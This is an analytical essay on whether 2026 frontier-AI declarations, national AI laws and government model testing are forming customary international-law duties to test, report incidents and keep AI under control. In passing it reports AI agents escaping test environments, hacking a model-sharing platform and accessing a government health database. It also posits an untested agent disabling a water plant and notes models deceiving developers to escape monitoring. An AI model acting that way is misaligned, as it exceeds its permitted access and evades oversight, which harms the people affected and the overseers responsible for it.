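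Military purchasing could still influence civilian models. Most of the governments in the 2025 consultations expected to buy AI from abroad, and some armed forces already use large language models. If enough defence ministries demanded independent tests before buying a model, developers might test every version to avoid maintaining two sets of standards. That influence would come from the ministries' power as customers rather than from international law.

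## Do statements on frontier AI express a legal duty, and does practice match them?

Civilian models have no equivalent of the law of war for governments to start from. Even so, in the autumn of 2026, at least 24 governments signed one or both of two statements on frontier AI: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. Whether either statement expresses a legal duty depends on its verbs, who is supposed to act, whether the governments rely on existing law, and whether anyone could tell if a state failed to comply.

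### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. Stubb's office announced 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Another country had apparently joined by 22 September, when the Dutch government published the text and Stanciuc counted 21 countries (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

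The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Every national signatory was a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister, and so had the authority to bind the state, but whether they did so depends on what they said.

The leaders "call for" three things:

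- Companies should develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

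A government that signed the Call asked for testing but did not promise it. If it then did nothing about testing, it would be inconsistent, but it would not have broken an undertaking.

The request about testing is also addressed to companies. The leaders ask them to write protocols that make testing mandatory, but a company can impose such a rule on itself and later drop it, so "mandatory" need not imply a legal duty. If the leaders wanted legislation, they could have asked governments for it in the second request. The requests to governments are too open-ended for anyone to identify a breach, since a state could claim to have explored a new institution after one meeting about it.

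Two sentences about AI itself use the stronger word "must". In one, the leaders say AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They give no reason, and they mention international law only in the next sentence, as a separate requirement. This may be an accident of drafting, but it makes it harder to argue that the leaders regard human control as an existing legal duty.

The second sentence is better evidence of opinio juris. It requires AI to be "developed and used in line with international law", so it covers building a model as well as using it. The experts on autonomous weapons left design and development out of their report the same month. A government that signed the Call could not easily argue later that international law is irrelevant to how a company on its territory builds a model. But the leaders did not say which rules apply, so the sentence supports the view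 that general duties cover AI but does not make those duties more precise.

The proposal for a new institution to set standards has the same drawback as Türkiye's request for a convention. Both can suggest that no binding standard exists yet. Türkiye's foreign minister was one of the signatories.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them on video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury secretary Scott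 Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Governments published the Paris call while its text and list of signatories were still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names only six governments but ten companies, one of which, Sakana AI, is missing from the Dutch list. In the Canadian version, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. States concluding a treaty would normally settle an authentic text before signing it.

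#### Does "commit" make it binding?

In Paris the signatories wrote "we commit today", a stronger verb than in the Call. Most of the government signatories held offices that allowed them to bind their states, and they made the commitment in public. If they had shown an intention to be bound, an informal title would not stop the commitment from being binding.

Bahrain, which signed both texts, lost a case on this point at the International Court of Justice in 1994. In December 1990, during a dispute with Qatar over islands and sea boundaries, its foreign minister signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha with the foreign ministers of Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The minutes recorded when Bahrain and Qatar could take the dispute to court. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to conclude a legal agreement, but the court held that the minutes were a binding agreement because they listed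 commitments that the parties had accepted.

The Court would probably not treat the Paris Declaration as it treated the Doha minutes. The minutes dealt with a specific question between states, whereas most of the Paris commitments are general and many apply to governments, researchers and companies together. A company cannot conclude a treaty with a state. In 1952 the Court rejected Britain's argument that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between Iran and Britain. The company signatures would not prevent the nine governments from binding one another, but they make it less likely that the governments intended to. The reasoning in the case between Burkina Faso and Mali also supports this conclusion, since nine governments already agreeing on a joint text could have made it a treaty.

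On 12 November, two of the signatories, Britain and Norway, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers subjects such as computing infrastructure and the testing of advanced models. To exclude any doubt about its legal status, the statement ends by saying that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The Paris text has no such sentence, which slightly supports the view that it is binding. But it would be odd for two governments to accept broad legal duties on a Monday and then, three days later, refuse to be bound by a plan to exchange know-how.

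#### The commitments one by one

The first of the declaration's three main commitments is that "policy makers, researchers and developers" will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It sets no deadline and does not divide the work, so nobody could say when a government had broken it. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and this commitment is easier to check. If a government institute tested twenty models and published nothing, other signatories could fairly complain. The institute might reply that all its findings were sensitive, which could often be true for tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons.

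The second commitment has the strongest language. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation. But the standards are those that each state's own authorities have established or recognised.

Suppose state A had signed the declaration before its regulator allowed the release of the untested agent that later disabled a water plant in state B. State A broke its commitment if it had a testing standard and the regulator waived it. If it had no standard, the developer had nothing to comply with, and the declaration does not clearly oblige a state to adopt one. The clause therefore puts a government with strict rules at greater risk of breach than one with no rules.

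Governments also "recognize the need to ensure that legal frameworks clarify responsibilities" for large-scale damage, including across borders. State A's lawyers could quote this as an admission that the law was unclear when the accident happened. State B's lawyers could answer that a government can only clarify responsibilities that already exist. They could add that the clause is probably about companies' liability to victims, since one of its stated aims is to give AI companies legal certainty. State B's reading is better, but a sentence recalling the duty to prevent cross-border harm would have avoided the argument.

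The companies made some of the most concrete promises. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They qualified their promise on outside testing, which they would support "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. None of these promises binds a state, and governments did not specifically commit to enforcing them.

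The third commitment concerns information sharing and early warning. The signatories recognise "the value" of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, which a government could satisfy without doing more than considering the matter. The last sentence is firmer, with policy makers committing to offer secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers who want to report serious risks. This is the clearest government commitment in the declaration, because it identifies who must act and anyone can check whether a channel exists. However, it would mostly help employees raise concerns with their own government, and it does not oblige that government to warn anyone else.

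The declaration uses stronger verbs than the Call, but it is weaker evidence of opinio juris because it does not contain the words "international law". Neither text is a national legal position. Costa Rica's paper on cyberspace applies the harm-prevention duty to digital technology, and is closer to a legal claim about dangerous AI models than anything in either text.

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. Stanciuc also points out that the declaration sets no shared risk limits, which is a more serious weakness for forming customary law. A customary rule can exist without penalties, but lawyers need to know what conduct it requires before they can check whether states follow it.

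### The earlier summit texts

Governments had been making statements about frontier AI for three years. Twenty-eight governments, including China's, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, according to Computer Weekly. In the extract published in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023), they name testing and evaluation as ways for developers to meet their responsibility for safety, but only "encourage" companies to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities.

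In May 2024 a smaller group met in Seoul. In the declaration the UK government published, leaders "call for" more international cooperation and "advocate for" suitable policies. Ten countries and the European Union also supported the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), whose title describes an intention. Sixteen companies separately made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to say which risks they would consider intolerable.

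The next two summits attracted more governments but gave less attention to dangerous capabilities. About sixty signatories, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. In February 2026, a larger group that included the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI and relied heavily on voluntary initiatives.

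In these texts, governments mostly repeated that testing is responsible, useful or necessary, without claiming that the law requires it. The signatories also kept changing. China signed at Bletchley in 2023 but did not sign the Call or the Paris Declaration of 2026, so a lawyer cannot treat the later texts as more precise versions of what China accepted.

### When does company testing become state practice?

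Developers' own tests do not count as state practice, since a company can start or stop testing without any government having taken a position. A state's decisions about developers can count, as when a parliament makes testing compulsory, a regulator blocks a release, or a court fines a developer for hiding an accident. If a law gave a private body public powers, such as letting an auditing firm stop a release, the firm's decision would be an exercise of state authority, and lawyers could reasonably count it. But audits that companies commission under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would remain the companies' own conduct.

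A government's decision not to regulate AI developers can also help show whether a legal duty exists, if the government explains that decision. Argentina's public commitment not to regulate AI pre-emptively is evidence against a general duty to require tests. The lack of an AI law is much weaker evidence when it results from inaction rather than a deliberate choice.

### What domestic laws require

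Several jurisdictions have gone further than statements. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both took effect in January 2026. Their main requirements are:

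| | Models or services covered | Testing and assessment | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer must evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks and misuse, and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents to EU and, where appropriate, national authorities without undue delay |
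| China | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment | Stop illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| South Korea | Systems above a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations that meet further criteria | The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Run a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents |
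| California | Models above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer must publish and follow its own plan for assessing catastrophic risks | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The laws all require somebody to assess the risks of certain powerful or widely used AI systems, but they agree on little else. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If it offers the model in the European Union, the Act presumes that the strictest duties apply. The same model is below the South Korean and Californian thresholds. China's rules depend on whether the public can use the service and whether it could influence opinion, rather than on the amount of computing.

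The tests also look for different dangers. China's security assessments focus largely on the content a service produces, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory material. A model could pass such a test and still be able to help someone break into a power station. California's law covers catastrophic risks but lets each developer choose its methods, and a developer can be fined for not following its own plan. If these laws showed a common practice, it would support a duty to have developers assess serious risks, but not a duty to run any particular test.

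Independent testing has even less support. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not generally require an outside body to do so. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they may report that they used none. A customary rule requiring testing by independent experts would therefore go further than either law.

Incident reporting looks more settled because several governments have set deadlines. New York's law, which is similar to California's and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. But these reports go to the developer's regulators. State A could require and receive an immediate report about its agent and still tell state B nothing. The European Union is a partial exception because its authorities can share information across 27 countries, but they do so under EU law. The laws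 are therefore much better evidence for a duty to collect incident reports than for a duty to warn other states.

Control of AI agents has the least specific legal support. None of the four laws sets a separate test for agents, although an agent built on a powerful model can fall under the general rules. Reportable incidents in California include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their most capable models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The companies that signed in Paris have promised more on shutdown than the four laws clearly require.

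#### How much weight do these laws deserve?

The European Union's 27 members apply the same AI Act because EU law obliges them to, so a court could give their conduct little weight as state practice. In 1969 the International Court of Justice gave little weight, for a similar reason, to boundaries drawn by states that were acting under the continental shelf convention. The governments' decision to adopt the Act is better evidence, because they had a choice then.

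California's law reflects the practice of one part of the United States, and the International Law Commission gives such practice less weight than that of the central government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A lawyer who cited California's law as American support for a customary rule would have to explain why the federal government wanted to remove such laws.

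A statute can also be stricter as written than as enforced. South Korea announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. That is a sensible way to introduce a difficult law, but it means early practice consists mainly of advice to companies.

The larger problem is opinio juris, the belief that a practice is legally required. The European Union based the AI Act mainly on its power to harmonise rules for its internal market. China's measures cite Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. South Korea's law aims to protect people's rights and dignity and to make the country more competitive, and California's legislature wanted to reduce catastrophic risks without holding back innovation. None of these reasons expresses a belief that customary law requires testing. A government could express that belief by telling parliament that its testing bill carries out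 a duty to prevent serious harm abroad.

The laws are stronger evidence of a permission than of a duty. The European Union and China regulate foreign developers that offer models in their markets, and in doing so claim a right to set conditions for entry. Other governments may complain about cost or discrimination while accepting that some conditions are lawful. This permission matters in trade disputes, but it adds little to states' powers because they could always regulate products sold on their territory.

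### Governments that test models themselves

Some governments test models themselves rather than rely entirely on developers' tests. Britain and the United States set up testing institutes after the Bletchley summit, and in late 2024 the institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Because these institutes are part of the state, their tests are state practice, unlike developers' tests.

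In Seoul several governments agreed to connect their institutes. The UK government announced that the network would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and monitor incidents. The Paris signatories recognised the network, by then called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as a way to make evaluation methods and results easier to compare. Britain and Norway also plan to exchange methods and knowledge through the UK's institute and AI Norway. A state that helps others test models is doing more than voicing support for testing.

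The institutes' work is still weak evidence of a duty, because the British and American institutes gained access to the models in 2024 through voluntary agreements with the developers. In the 1960 case about the Portuguese enclaves, the claim that India had a duty to let troops and armed police pass failed because India had been free to refuse. A developer's freedom to refuse a government test similarly suggests that nobody regards the test as legally required. The comparison is not exact, because a developer is not a state, but a government that accepts the refusal also shows that it sees no duty to insist on the test.

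The disclaimer in the British–Norwegian statement concerns only that statement's legal effect. It prevents anyone from citing the two governments' plans to exchange testing methods as a new legal obligation, but an older duty to prevent harm would remain. The disclaimer therefore does not prove that the governments think they have no duty to test.

Secrecy reduces the value of government testing as state practice. Institutes have good reason to withhold results that would help an attacker, and developers may share a model only if the institute protects their trade secrets. But other states need to know at least that a test took place, what kind of danger it covered and how the government responded to the result. The publicly accessible repository planned in Paris could supply some of this information. If governments build it, it may contribute more to a future customary rule than the declaration's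 strongest verbs, because states could compare one another's conduct as well as their promises.

The most useful evidence of a legal duty would be a government delaying a model's release after a bad test result and citing other states' safety as a legal reason. If a government found a serious danger in testing but let the developer decide whether to release the model, that would be evidence against such a duty, however good the test was.

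### Which norms have the most support?

The most general duty has much more legal support than the more precise duties that would restrain developers. Reporting to national authorities is unusual because several laws require it in some form, but the governments have not presented it as an international obligation.

| Candidate norm | State practice | Opinio juris | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
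| Take reasonable steps to prevent frontier models from causing serious harm abroad | Risk rules in several major jurisdictions, though written mainly for domestic reasons | Strong for physical and environmental harm. The Call says AI must be developed in line with international law | An existing duty that probably covers physical harm from AI, with less certainty for other harm |
| Have developers assess frontier models before release | Compulsory assessment in several jurisdictions, with different thresholds and dangers | An argument from the duty to assess cross-border risks. The recent statements treat testing mainly as policy | Arguable as part of the existing duty, but not an established separate rule |
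| Have independent experts test frontier models | Some government testing, often voluntary, and few general legal requirements | Very weak. The Call only requests it, and developers qualified their promise in Paris | A policy aim |
| Collect reports of serious incidents from developers | Binding rules in the European Union and California, with related duties elsewhere | Little sign that governments think international law requires it | Growing domestic practice |
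| Warn other states about a dangerous model or incident | Information sharing among some governments, mostly without a legal duty | Some support from *Corfu Channel* and environmental law when a state knows of a specific danger | Arguable for a known danger, but not a general reporting duty |
| Keep powerful models and agents under human control, with a way to shut them down | Few specific laws, and company promises that do not count | The Call says "must" but does not present control as an existing legal duty | A political commitment for civilian AI |
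| Give whistleblowers a safe way to report serious AI risks | Protection in some domestic laws, including California's | A firm political commitment in Paris, without a claim about international law | A domestic safeguard, not a customary rule |

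## What follows if the United States, China and others disagree

A duty to have frontier models tested by independent experts would burden the United States and China most, and neither has accepted one. The United States has rejected global control of AI outright, while China has praised safety and cooperation without saying that the law requires testing. The difference matters under international law because a state that clearly objects to a rule while it is forming can avoid being bound by it, while a state that stays silent may be bound.

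### What the powers have said

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 22 September, President Trump told the Assembly that his government would encourage AI rather than restrain it, and he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling it, Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

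The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, nevertheless warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had told the Council a year earlier that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

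The United States does want some outside checks on developers. On 29 September, several companies joined Trump in signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. American companies may therefore do some of what supporters of a testing duty want. But because the accord is voluntary, it is not evidence that Washington thinks international law requires any of this.

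In *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), carried by BNN Bloomberg, Reuters described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. China's own statements are more mixed. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council to support the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad consensus. He also defended every state's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. Xinhua's detailed Chinese-language account of the speech (2026) includes no duty to test models before release.

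In its July paper to the UN's permanent cyber forum, China proposed a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*). The proposal covers only one kind of danger and, like Türkiye's call for a convention, suggests that no binding standard exists yet. China also claimed in the paper that each country may choose its own path of AI development, and its lawyers could later cite that claim against a compulsory test. The same month, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China had proposed.

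Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that humans must control AI, but that each state should choose its own controls. Russia also wants any dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting (2026). Consensus would let Russia block a treaty text it disliked, but would not give it the same power over customary law, which forms without a vote.

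Many developing countries worry less about untested models than about losing access to AI. Pakistan's foreign minister called this danger "gatekeeping" at the Council meeting. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. These countries have some reason to worry. Tao and Sun recount that in June the US administration moved, on national security grounds, to block non-US residents from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company suspended access worldwide.

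A testing duty could add to this problem if only a few countries had the staff and computers to run the tests, because those countries could then influence which models everyone else may use. Pakistan might therefore accept testing only if governments shared their methods and results. That condition would narrow the rule, but a rule that most developing countries opposed would hardly be representative.

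### The US–China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts are almost identical, but the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI", and it promises the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

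Neither text obliges a government to use the channel. The United States and the Soviet Union left a similar gap when they set up their nuclear hotline in 1963. They did not commit until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

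A duty to report would need much more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists some of what the two governments would have to agree on: what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. For instance, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government might regard it as an ordinary crime and see no reason to report it.

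By early November the plans were slightly more ambitious. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

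Bessent described this agreement in two ways in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One version covered "any military decisions" made by AI, and the other said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is much narrower, because a general could approve an operation and let AI choose every target in it. Fu had told the Security Council in September that humans must always keep the final decision on military uses, so the two governments seem to share a general principle. But by 28 November neither had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

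The United States and China are competing as hard as before. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in data centres abroad. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments have not yet made a shared commitment to civilian testing. In the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

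### How a state can object to a new rule

A state that objects to a customary rule while the rule is forming is not bound by it as long as the state keeps objecting. The International Law Commission requires a persistent objector to express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. The main precedent is the 1951 fisheries case, in which the judges rejected the ten-mile limit on bays as a general rule and said that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

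An objecting state must avoid significant contradictions and repeat its objection when the circumstances call for it, though it need not protest at every meeting. Its own conduct can count against it, as it did for the United States in the *Domingues* case of 2002. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights was considering a death sentence for a crime committed at age 16. It held that the ban on such sentences was a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no state can opt out. It also noted that the United States had partly accepted the standard, for example by setting a minimum age of 18 for the federal death penalty.

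A duty to test AI models is far from being a peremptory norm, so the United States could object to it. But Trump's and Kratsios's statements in September are probably not clear enough to count as an objection. They rejected "global governance" and a "globalist scheme", terms that suggest an international authority over AI. A customary duty to test would need no such authority, since each state could carry it out through its own laws. An effective objection would have to address the duty itself, with a statement such as "The United States does not accept that customary international law requires states to have AI models tested before release." The United States has plenty of time to object, because the rule is not close to forming.

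The White House accord would be consistent with such an objection, because a government can encourage outside audits while denying that the law requires them. Washington would contradict the objection if it accused China of breaking international law by allowing the release of an untested model. Bessent complained about dangerous Chinese models but did not make that accusation.

States sometimes drop their objections. Japan, Britain and the United States resisted as other countries widened their territorial seas from three nautical miles to twelve, but all three had adopted twelve miles by the end of 1988. If a future US president accepted a testing duty that already bound other states, the United States would lose its exemption, and the next president could not restore it by objecting again.

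### Who is specially affected by frontier AI?

Which states support a rule matters, as well as how many. In its 1969 North Sea judgment, the International Court of Justice also looked for participation by "specially affected" states, those whose interests the rule affects most. For AI, these could be the states with frontier developers or those exposed to the effects of their models.

The argument for giving more weight to the developers' home states is that they would have to change their laws and delay their companies' releases. The United States made a related argument in 2006, when it told the Red Cross that a study of the customary law of war had given too little weight to states with the most experience of armed conflict. If home states' views counted for more, the United States and China would have by far the most influence, and an American objection would probably prevent a general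 rule from forming.

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen took the opposite approach to nuclear weapons in a 1996 dissent. He reasoned that because their use could destroy every state, a state could be specially affected by the consequences of a nuclear war without owning any weapons. The argument fits frontier AI best if the technology's worst dangers are real and global, but smaller incidents already support it. Australia did not build the OpenAI agent that accessed its health statistics, yet it has an obvious interest in how the United States supervises OpenAI.

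The International Law Commission's examples favour counting both the states where developers work and the states exposed to the technology. For a rule on foreign investment, the Commission would consider the countries that investment comes from as well as those that receive it. It also warns that "specially affected" does not mean powerful. By the same reasoning, a lawyer assessing a testing duty should look at the United States and China, but also at countries such as Australia that have suffered an incident or depend heavily on foreign models. Support from exposed states would be important, but it could not fully replace practice by the states where developers work.

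Other states could claim to be affected in different ways. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to their critical minerals when they spoke at the General Assembly. That link would give them a strong claim to be heard on a rule about trade in AI hardware, but it has little bearing on a rule about testing models before release.

### A rule for some states only

A smaller group of states can develop a particular custom, which binds only those that accept it among themselves. The states could be neighbours or share an interest, such as testing AI, but they would still need a general practice within the group and a belief that the practice is legally required.

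Acceptance matters more here than for general custom. In 1949 Colombia sheltered a Peruvian politician, Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, in its embassy in Lima. It claimed that a Latin American custom let it decide for itself whether his alleged offence was political. The International Court of Justice found the region's practice too inconsistent to prove such a custom. It added that even if the custom existed, it could not have bound Peru, because Peru had refused to ratify the treaties that contained the rule.

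Two states can form a binding custom between themselves. In the 1960 case about the Portuguese enclaves, the Court upheld Portugal's right of passage across India for private persons, civil officials and goods, because the two sides had followed that practice for more than a century. It rejected Portugal's claim to move troops and armed police. The United States and China could in principle develop a similar custom of warning each other through their incident channel. They would have to come to treat these warnings as an obligation to each other, and it would probably take many incidents before anyone could tell whether they did.

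### Forty states declare a duty to test

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, forty states, including some from every region, declare that international law already requires independent testing of frontier models before release, and each passes a law requiring such testing. The United States replies that it accepts no such duty. China says AI must be safe and benefit humanity, but does not mention the duty. The other 151 members of the United Nations say nothing.

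A general rule would probably not form at first. The forty states are only about a fifth of UN members, and few of them would have had a frontier model to test. The United States and China are the two most important host states, and the United States has objected while China has not acted. Without a general rule, the United States would not need an exemption and China's silence would not matter yet.

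The forty states might not be bound either. They have said what they think the law is, but they have not promised to follow the rule if they are wrong. They could solve this by adding that they accept independent testing as an obligation towards one another. Otherwise, they would need to act as if it were one. Suppose France let a company skip the tests, Kenya protested that this was unlawful, and France answered that an exception applied. A few such exchanges would be much better evidence of a particular custom than the original declaration.

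The position could change if another hundred states joined over the next decade and regulators began to stop untested models. Lawyers could then argue that general custom had formed. The United States would be exempt if it had kept objecting. China would find it harder to claim an exemption. It had good reason to respond to a claim about its own developers, and plenty of lawyers who could do so, so other states could treat its silence as some evidence of acceptance.

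China would have a reasonable defence while the forty were speaking only in general terms. It could say that its July 2026 paper asked for an international standard and defended each country's freedom to choose its own path. That defence would be much weaker if one of the forty accused China of breaching the duty over a particular Chinese model and China disputed only the facts. If the rule became general, it would bind China even if China's silence had not counted as acceptance, because customary law does not require every state's consent.

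Once the rule existed, it would also bind the 151 silent states, even though silence from an understaffed foreign ministry would do little to help the rule form.

| If the law is read this way | The forty | United States | China | Other 151 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No custom has formed | Not bound to require independent tests | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| A particular custom has formed among the forty | Bound towards one another | Not bound | Not bound | Bound only if they accept it |
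| A general custom has formed and the United States has kept objecting | Bound | Exempt | Bound, unless it objected in time | Bound, unless they objected in time |
| The existing duty to prevent serious harm covers AI | Must take reasonable steps | Must take reasonable steps | Must take reasonable steps | Must take reasonable steps |

The last row matters most because the United States could reject a new duty of independent testing and still be bound by the much older duty to prevent serious harm to other states. If an untested American AI agent killed people in another country, the United States would still have to explain why its government's precautions were reasonable. The forty states could cite their testing laws to show what careful governments do. The United States could reply that its companies' auditors had done the job equally well, and the dispute would then at least be about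 whether the precautions worked.

### Four possible results

The declarations might produce no new rule. A state accused of allowing the release of an untested AI system could then say that it had made a domestic policy choice, subject only to the duties it already had. National laws, trade restrictions and political agreements would still regulate AI.

A rule that bound only some states would do more, especially if the group included a few large markets. Its members could compare tests and hold one another to a common standard. But exempting a persistent objector would have wider effects in AI than usual. Norway's exemption from the ten-mile limit concerned only its own coast, whereas an American exemption would cover several of the companies that build the most capable models, which people use all over the world.

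A minimal rule for all states would demand less, but it could include the countries that matter most. It might require states to investigate serious risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them and warn another state about a specific danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements they could all support. One example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. That ban would add little to existing law, because treaties already prohibit such weapons. A duty to warn would add more, and the United States and China have at least agreed to create a channel for such warnings.

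Finally, rival groups might develop incompatible rules. The forty might require independent tests, China's new organisation might adopt a different standard, and the United States might rely on its companies' auditors. Fu told the Security Council that exclusive groups would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. China has an interest in saying so while it faces American chip restrictions, but the legal danger is real. If each group claimed that its own form of testing was legally required, their practice would be inconsistent. Differences of this kind helped to defeat the ten-mile limit in 1951.

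Rival standards could make people safer than no rule, at least for a few years, because each group of countries would test for some dangers. But the standards would become harder to merge once companies and regulators had invested in them. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on which dangers a test must cover while letting each country choose who carries it out.

A minimal duty for all states, with stricter commitments among willing ones, looks like the most achievable result. The minimal duty has a basis in existing law, and the stricter commitments do not depend on American or Chinese consent. This would fall well short of what the forty wanted. The United States would have to be careful about its developers, but other states could not dictate how.

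### Does open disagreement help?

Governments often defend national positions by arguing that even disagreement makes states more predictable. If the United States says it will not recognise a duty to test, other countries can stop waiting for one. They can test American models themselves before hospitals use them, or make access to test results a condition of buying them. Without the statement, an importing country might assume that the United States had checked a model when nobody had. The statement also helps companies predict which government will regulate them.

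The statement has to be specific to be useful in this way. Australia cannot tell from Trump's rejection of a globalist scheme whether the United States would warn it about another agent inside a government database. Each government could clarify this in a short paper, naming the office that handles incidents and describing the kind of evidence that would lead it to contact another state. Governments could do this even if they disagree about testing, just as they have set up a directory of contacts for cyber incidents despite their dispute over sovereignty.

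Asking governments for clear legal positions too early risks locking in opposition. Officials who have not decided whether they accept a testing duty may reject it because that is the safest answer. Other departments then plan around the rejection, and a later government needs a reason to reverse it. China's vagueness is frustrating, but it leaves Beijing room to accept independent tests without reversing itself. Kratsios's warnings, repeated a year apart, leave Washington less room to do so.

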